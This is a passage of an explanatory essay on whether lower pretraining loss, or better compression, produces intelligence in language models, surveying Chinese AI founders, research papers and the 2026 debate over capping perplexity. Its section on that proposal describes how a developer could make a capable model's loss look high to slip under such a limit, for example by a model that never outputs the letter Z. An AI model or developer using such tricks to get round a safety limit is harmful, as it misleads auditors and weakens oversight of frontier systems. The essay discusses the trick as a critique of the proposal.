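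The two uses are nevertheless related, because a longer context can make the next token easier to predict. In Yang's example of an arithmetic sequence, a model given only the number 7 can't predict what comes next, but a model given 3 and 7 can predict 11 with certainty. Yang also described the history of language models as a series of increases in context, from about five words in word2vec, an early method for representing words, to hundreds of thousands of tokens. He said that with a context of a billion tokens, today's problems would disappear. The mathematics doesn't support that claim, since it shows only that more context never increases the expected number of bits an ideal predictor needs to encode the next token.

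### DeepSeek-OCR and text as images

In October 2025 another Chinese company, DeepSeek, presented a method that does make the context smaller. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) turns pages of text into images. An encoder converts each image into a small number of vision tokens, and a language model with 3 billion parameters reconstructs the text from them. Encoding a page of 640 text tokens as 64 vision tokens is tenfold compression. The method is meant to save computation, which in a standard transformer grows with the square of the input length.

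The model recovered about 97% of the text when the compression was below tenfold, but only about 60% at twentyfold, so the method is lossy. The compression ratio is measured in tokens instead of bits. A text token is one entry from a fixed vocabulary, while a vision token is a long list of numbers that can hold much more information, so tenfold compression doesn't mean a file would be ten times smaller.

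In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the text the model was really reading by replacing the words on the test pages with random strings of letters. In the mode that uses 64 vision tokens, accuracy fell from 88% to 20%. PaddleOCR, a conventional program that separates recognising characters from interpreting language, lost only about 5 percentage points and scored 90%.

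Information theory would predict part of this fall. A random choice among 52 upper-case and lower-case letters takes 5.7 bits to encode, more than four times as many as a character of ordinary English. A model that has to fit a page into very few tokens saves space by using its knowledge of English, which doesn't help with random letters.

The more serious problem is that the model's guesses look like correct readings. When Liang and colleagues changed "Speaker" to "Squeaker" in one sentence, the model read "Square". It also turned "rebound" into "rebroadcast". Chiang's photocopier made the same kind of error, and DeepSeek-OCR stores nothing that would correct it. The model also broke down on texts of 8,000 to 10,500 tokens, a poor result for a method meant to help with long contexts.

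### Base models or applications

The sufficiency claim had practical consequences in China, where investors disagreed about whether start-ups should train their own base models, the general models on which applications run. The best-known opponent, Zhu Xiaohu of the investment firm GSR Ventures, funded only applications. He argued that the hard part was finding a product that enough people wanted, and that more money or staff would not help.

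Yang told Tencent News that he cared less about finding such a product within a year or two than about changing the world over the next ten or twenty. He also warned that companies building only applications might not survive the next generation of models. Many firms had spent years developing customer service and dialogue systems, and general language models then made much of that work obsolete. Yang made an exception for simple tasks that existing models did well, such as writing advertising copy.

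If better compression leads to general intelligence, then money spent on a base model improves every application, while specialised work soon loses its value. The same reasoning is also an argument for raising a lot of money. Before founding Moonshot, Yang calculated that he would need at least $100 million within a few months. By February 2024 the company had reportedly raised over $1 billion in a single round, and Yang told Overseas Unicorn that true AGI would need hundreds of billions.

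Both men had interests at stake. Yang was raising money when he spoke to Tencent News. Caixin Global reports that GSR Ventures had invested in his previous company, Recurrent AI, and later joined four other investors in an arbitration claim over how Yang and a co-founder left Recurrent to start Moonshot.

An investor can also accept the sufficiency claim and still agree with Zhu about where to invest, because the claim is about what models will be able to do, not who will profit from them. In 2026 an unofficial transcript of an investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, circulated in China, though Liang has not confirmed it. According to the translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he told investors that model companies could not take most of the industry's profits, because there were too many of them and their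 rivals could catch up with enough time and money.

A founder can favour base models without relying on the compression claim. In a July 2024 interview, translated by ChinaTalk as *Deepseek*, Liang called Zhu logically consistent but said Zhu's approach was better suited to companies that make money quickly. Liang focused on research because he thought AI was in a period of rapid technical innovation and that China should contribute to it instead of following others.

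Yang also thought that user data would eventually improve models more than scaling the base model would, and that a company that neglected its users might never reach AGI. He therefore regarded Kimi as part of the research as well as a source of income.

### What Yang proposed to scale next

Yang had changed his mind about what to scale by November 2024, when Moonshot introduced k0-math, a model that works through math problems step by step and goes back when it finds a mistake. In KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, Yang says that adding computing power may no longer directly improve models, because high-quality data have become scarce. He expected pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to improve models for another half or full generation. He expected the focus to move then to reinforcement learning, in which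 a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards.

Yang presented this as another form of scaling. He had partly predicted it in February, when he compared AI to a box with a power cable and a data cable and said the next generation would have to unplug the data cable and learn from data it generated itself.

But the change is larger than the word "scaling" suggests, because in November Yang proposed changing the training objective. In February he had defended video models by saying they shared the same objective as text models. A reward for a correct proof does not measure how many bits the proof takes to encode, so the coding identity no longer describes the training objective. Yang also said that the main difficulty was now judging whether the model's reasoning was right. Next-token prediction avoids that difficulty because the text already contains the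 answer.

Pre-training remained important to Moonshot, which began to emphasise how efficiently its models learned. Yang had already told Overseas Unicorn that companies compete to improve the scaling law. One way to do this is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, so the model can be larger without needing more computation. With Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot stressed token efficiency, or how much a model improves per token of training data.

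The emphasis on models that learn more from each token fits the compression view better than reinforcement learning does, because under prequential coding such a model gives a shorter description of the same data.

*Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 improved "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over the previous generation. If this refers to the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, K3 would need about 40% as much as its predecessor. The announcement credits changes to the architecture, training methods and data, but it doesn't define the measure, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the gain came from better compression.

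### What other founders say

Liang Wenfeng also expected general intelligence to come from language models, but his argument did not involve compression. In Yu's interview *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he suggested that the essence of human intelligence may be language, and that what people experience as thinking might be the weaving of language in their heads. If so, a system that mastered language would also have mastered thought, however it had learned. Liang's argument resembles Yang's point that text has passed through human brains, but it gives language a much more central role.

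The two founders also seem to disagree about video. In February 2024 Yang said that one of the next two milestones was a unified model of the world covering text, images and video. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of leaked minutes from the 2026 investor meeting, reports that Liang considered world models irrelevant to reaching higher levels of intelligence. According to the unofficial transcript, he saw no ceiling to scaling language models, but thought the main unsolved problem was continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He admitted that nobody had found a method that worked.

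The founders of Zhipu, another Chinese model developer, rely less on any single principle. Tang Jie, the company's founder, spoke alongside Yang at a Beijing summit on 10 January 2026, which ChinaTalk covered in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that Tang proposed judging models by "Intelligence Efficiency", the intelligence gained per unit of resources, as the returns from scaling diminish. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that the main bottleneck shifts over time between computing power, data and algorithms. Both views are compatible with the measurement claim but don't depend on it.

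Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the start-up ModelBest, is associated with the idea of "capability density", which sounds closer to the slogan. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines it as a model's ability per parameter, measured relative to other models. The "law" is the observation that the highest density doubles every few months. If it doubles every 3.5 months, a model could match the ability of one nearly eleven times its size from a year earlier.

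The Densing Law is about fitting more ability into a smaller model, whereas the slogan is about encoding data in fewer bits. The two are connected through the loss, since better data, algorithms and architecture can lower a model's loss without making it larger. But density is calculated from benchmark scores, so the law can't show that compression produces ability.

Factual recall seems to be an exception to the trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026 could recall. If the Densing Law applied to facts, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured change was about a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though ability per parameter had risen on reasoning benchmarks. This makes sense if many facts can't be inferred from others. For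 example, a model has to store an obscure person's date of birth.

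## Does better compression mean more intelligence?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the measurement claim on 31 public models, including versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. To get text that none of the models had seen, they collected recent web pages, code from GitHub and mathematics papers, roughly 100 to 130 million characters of each. They chose 12 benchmarks and matched each collection to those in the same area, such as programming tests for the code and mathematics problems for the papers.

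Models split text into tokens differently, so the team compared them by bits per character rather than bits per token. It gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95. (At −1, all the models would lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line.) The square of this correlation is about 0.9, which means a straight line accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in scores.

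That is strong evidence, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. Huang and colleagues use average benchmark scores as a proxy for intelligence, and all their tasks fit in a short context. They also focus on base models, partly because of a common belief at the time, since undermined by reasoning models, that later training hardly changes a model's intelligence. The correlation also doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores, since spending more on computing power and data improves both.

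Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming part with newer models and saw no clear correlation. They suspected that the benchmark scores were unreliable, because some developers mix instruction examples into pretraining, which inflates their scores, and because base models often fail for trivial reasons. StarCoder2-3B, for example, gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark. The team briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 extra examples, just enough to teach the expected format, and StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell to one. They also extended the tests to several programming languages and to explaining and repairing code.

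The correlation then returned, at −0.956, but between bits per character and the *logarithm* of the score. This means that each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If one step takes a model from 10 points to 15, the next takes it to 22.5 and the one after to about 34. Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result by noting that a short stretch of this curve looks straight. They chose the logarithm after comparing both fits. The curve must eventually flatten, though, because no score can exceed 100%. In both studies, models that compress code better also program better, but the studies disagree about how much ability the next saved bit will bring. This affects forecasts based on loss.

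Loss is most informative when models are trained on the same data. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) compared models of different sizes from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed similarly. When the data differ, the comparison is less fair, because a model trained on text similar to the test text has an advantage. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) therefore used benchmarks instead of loss to compare public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. In its small-scale experiments, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, so the data a model compresses seems to matter at least as much as the method.

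### Good compressors that predict badly

Huang and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, treat predictors and compressors as interchangeable. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved that a compressor must be monotone to be turned into an equally good predictor. A monotone compressor preserves order, so if one text comes before another alphabetically, its code does too. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it assigns slices of the interval in order.

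Their construction feeds random bits to the decompressor. It produces a text with a ten-bit code whenever the random bits begin with that code, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so texts with shorter codes are more probable. To predict the next token, the predictor works out what share of all random strings leads to each continuation. With a monotone compressor, the strings that produce a given opening are next to each other, so the predictor can find the two ends of that range by repeated halving instead of trying every string. The resulting predictor is as good as the compressor, and converting it back into a compressor adds at most 2 bits for the whole text.

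Without monotonicity, the gap can be very large. A file might contain a million random-looking bits that a program generated from a 128-bit key, followed by the key itself. A compressor can read the key at the end and store only that. A predictor working from left to right reaches the million bits before the key. If the generator is cryptographically sound, it can do no better than chance on them, so it needs about a million bits to encode them. Mazor and colleagues show that such cases exist if one-way functions do. Cryptographers widely believe that these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

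This doesn't affect the coding identity for language models, which compress through arithmetic coding. But it means a program can be an excellent compressor without being able to predict what comes next, which helps explain why predictors built from ordinary compressors do so badly, as the one built from gzip did with photographs.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, turned the measurement claim into a policy proposal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's loss record and proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

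OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses use natural logarithms, so dividing them by 0.693 gives 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. If the models split the code into the same tokens, the third model could compress it into 23% less space than GPT-3.5.

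Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to this record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the change came because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster decline is partly catch-up and may not last.

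The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits it had little held-out data, and recent models may do well on code simply because developers now train them on more of it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Ord's doubt but does not share it. The post points to the flat part of the graph, where loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, almost entirely through post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

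Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training set-up or the test format, and a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan's comparison includes these OpenAI models:

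| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 compresses best of the four models but scores below the reasoning models o1 and o3. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart at almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues' result can still hold for base models, but it doesn't extend to the finished systems that people use.

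In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a drop in loss, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The estimate barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which weakens Ord's objection about code. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

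Developers can also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and since −log₂ 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. Their example shows that a high loss is weak evidence that a model is incapable, particularly if its developer wants the loss to be high.

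### Chollet and the learning of new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, objects to the claim that better compression is sufficient for intelligence because he defines intelligence differently. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill alone is a bad measure of intelligence, since a developer can make a system skilled at almost any single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

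Chollet's definition of intelligence includes a measure of how hard it is to generalise from training to a new task. T is the shortest program that performs best on everything a system met in training, and S is the shortest program that handles the new task well enough. The difficulty is K(S|T)/K(S), the share of S that T doesn't supply. If S is 1,000 bits long and T supplies 900 of them, the difficulty is 0.1. If T supplies only 100, the difficulty is 0.9, and even a system that has compressed its training experience perfectly still has to learn most of the solution.

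In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive environments whose rules the player must discover by acting. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models scored below 1% in March 2026, while Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

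Systems that start from next-token prediction can therefore solve puzzles designed to resist memorisation. It is harder to say how much of this ability comes from compression, because OpenAI improved both pretraining and later training between o3 and Astra. The two ARC-AGI-3 results are more revealing, because they differ by almost 30 points due to the set-up around the model, which doesn't alter its pretraining loss. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step before answering doesn't lower a model's perplexity either. The scores also don't account for how much a model practised on similar puzzles, which would count against it under Chollet's definition.

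Prequential coding rewards efficient learning, because systems that learn faster get shorter codes. This gives defenders of the slogan a good reply, but it covers only learning from the data being encoded. If that data contains few unfamiliar tasks, a system can have a very short code and still learn such tasks slowly.

### What a model should forget

A model of limited size can't store everything, and how it saves space may explain some of its mistakes. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and Li, 2025) treats a language model as a two-part code for text made of grammar and facts. Grammar recurs everywhere, so the model learns it early. Facts follow a long-tailed distribution, with a few common and most rare, and the model learns them roughly in order of frequency. Each increase in data or model size lets the model learn rarer facts, so the loss falls along a power law,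 matching the observed scaling laws.

The same reasoning accounts for some made-up answers. Suppose a person's date of birth appears twice in the training data, and storing it would take 40 bits and save 15 bits each time it appears. Storing it would take more bits than the 30 it saves, so the best compressor leaves it out. The model has still learned what a date looks like, so it gives a plausible one when asked. Chiang blamed lossy compression for such errors in ChatGPT, while Pan and colleagues' account implies that they result from compressing *well* with limited capacity.

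In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin and colleagues describe training itself as lossy compression, which discards some information. They measure how much information a network's internal states keep about the input and how much of it helps to predict what follows. An ideal network would keep only the information that helps. They find that pretraining brings models close to this ideal, and that the closest models tend to do better on benchmarks. This supports a link between compression and ability, but the slogan refers to lossless compression, which keeps all the information.

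The two kinds of compression are easy to reconcile, since a network with limited capacity shortens its lossless code by discarding details that don't help predict the next token. But information that helps predict the next token may not be useful for anything else, as Yang's water glass example showed.

Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, regards compression as a means to an end. In *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022), Ma, Tsao and Shum argue that an intelligent system has no reason to pursue the shortest possible description. Nobody can compute it, and it would have no usable structure. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, so a reader can't find a particular topic in it without decompressing it.

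Ma and colleagues propose an objective that rewards organisation as well as brevity. A network should need few bits to encode each category on its own but many to encode the whole collection, which pulls pictures of cats together and pushes them away from pictures of trucks. Defenders can answer that ordinary prediction produces such structure even when the objective doesn't require it, as it did in OpenAI's iGPT. But Sutskever's theory doesn't explain that result, so their answer relies on an observation about neural networks, not on anything that compression guarantees.

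### Whether reinforcement learning refutes the claim

Reinforcement learning doesn't reward short codes, so its gains look like evidence against the sufficiency claim. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps not on tasks whose answers are hard to check. If the sufficiency claim means that a model's loss determines its ability, Kaplan's figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 refute it.

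The obvious answer is that all these models were compressors first. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers made o1, o3 and GPT-5 by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the view that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

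Some arithmetic supports pretraining a model before applying reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average falls to about 0.01 bits per attempt. Text, by contrast, supplies a correct answer at every token. Reinforcement learning on hard problems would be impractically slow with a model that almost never found a solution, and pretraining makes successes common enough to learn from.

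Many methods also penalise the model for drifting away from its pretrained version. With such a penalty, the best possible outcome has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model gives correct proofs a total probability of 1%, a correct proof earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.2. The factor e⁵ is about 148, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 148:99 and the probability to about 60%. Training has made correct proofs much more likely, but the model could already produce them. This is the ideal result for one fixed penalty. Over many rounds with a weaker penalty, a model's behavior can become very different from that of the pretrained model.

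Compressing human data isn't always necessary, either. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level only by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a winner that a program can identify, which is what reinforcement learning needs. For open-ended language tasks, developers have so far started with a pretrained model.

Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, compression is a necessary first step, but developers have little need to improve it further. This is very different from the claim that ever better compression leads to general intelligence.

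Defenders could still describe reinforcement learning as a different kind of compression. Raising the probability of the correct proofs from 1% to 60% reduces the number of bits needed to encode that a proof is correct from 6.6 to 0.7, so the trained model compresses correct proofs better. But the reward determined which proofs counted as correct, and the code length could not have done this. Hutter's theory separates compression from utility in the same way.
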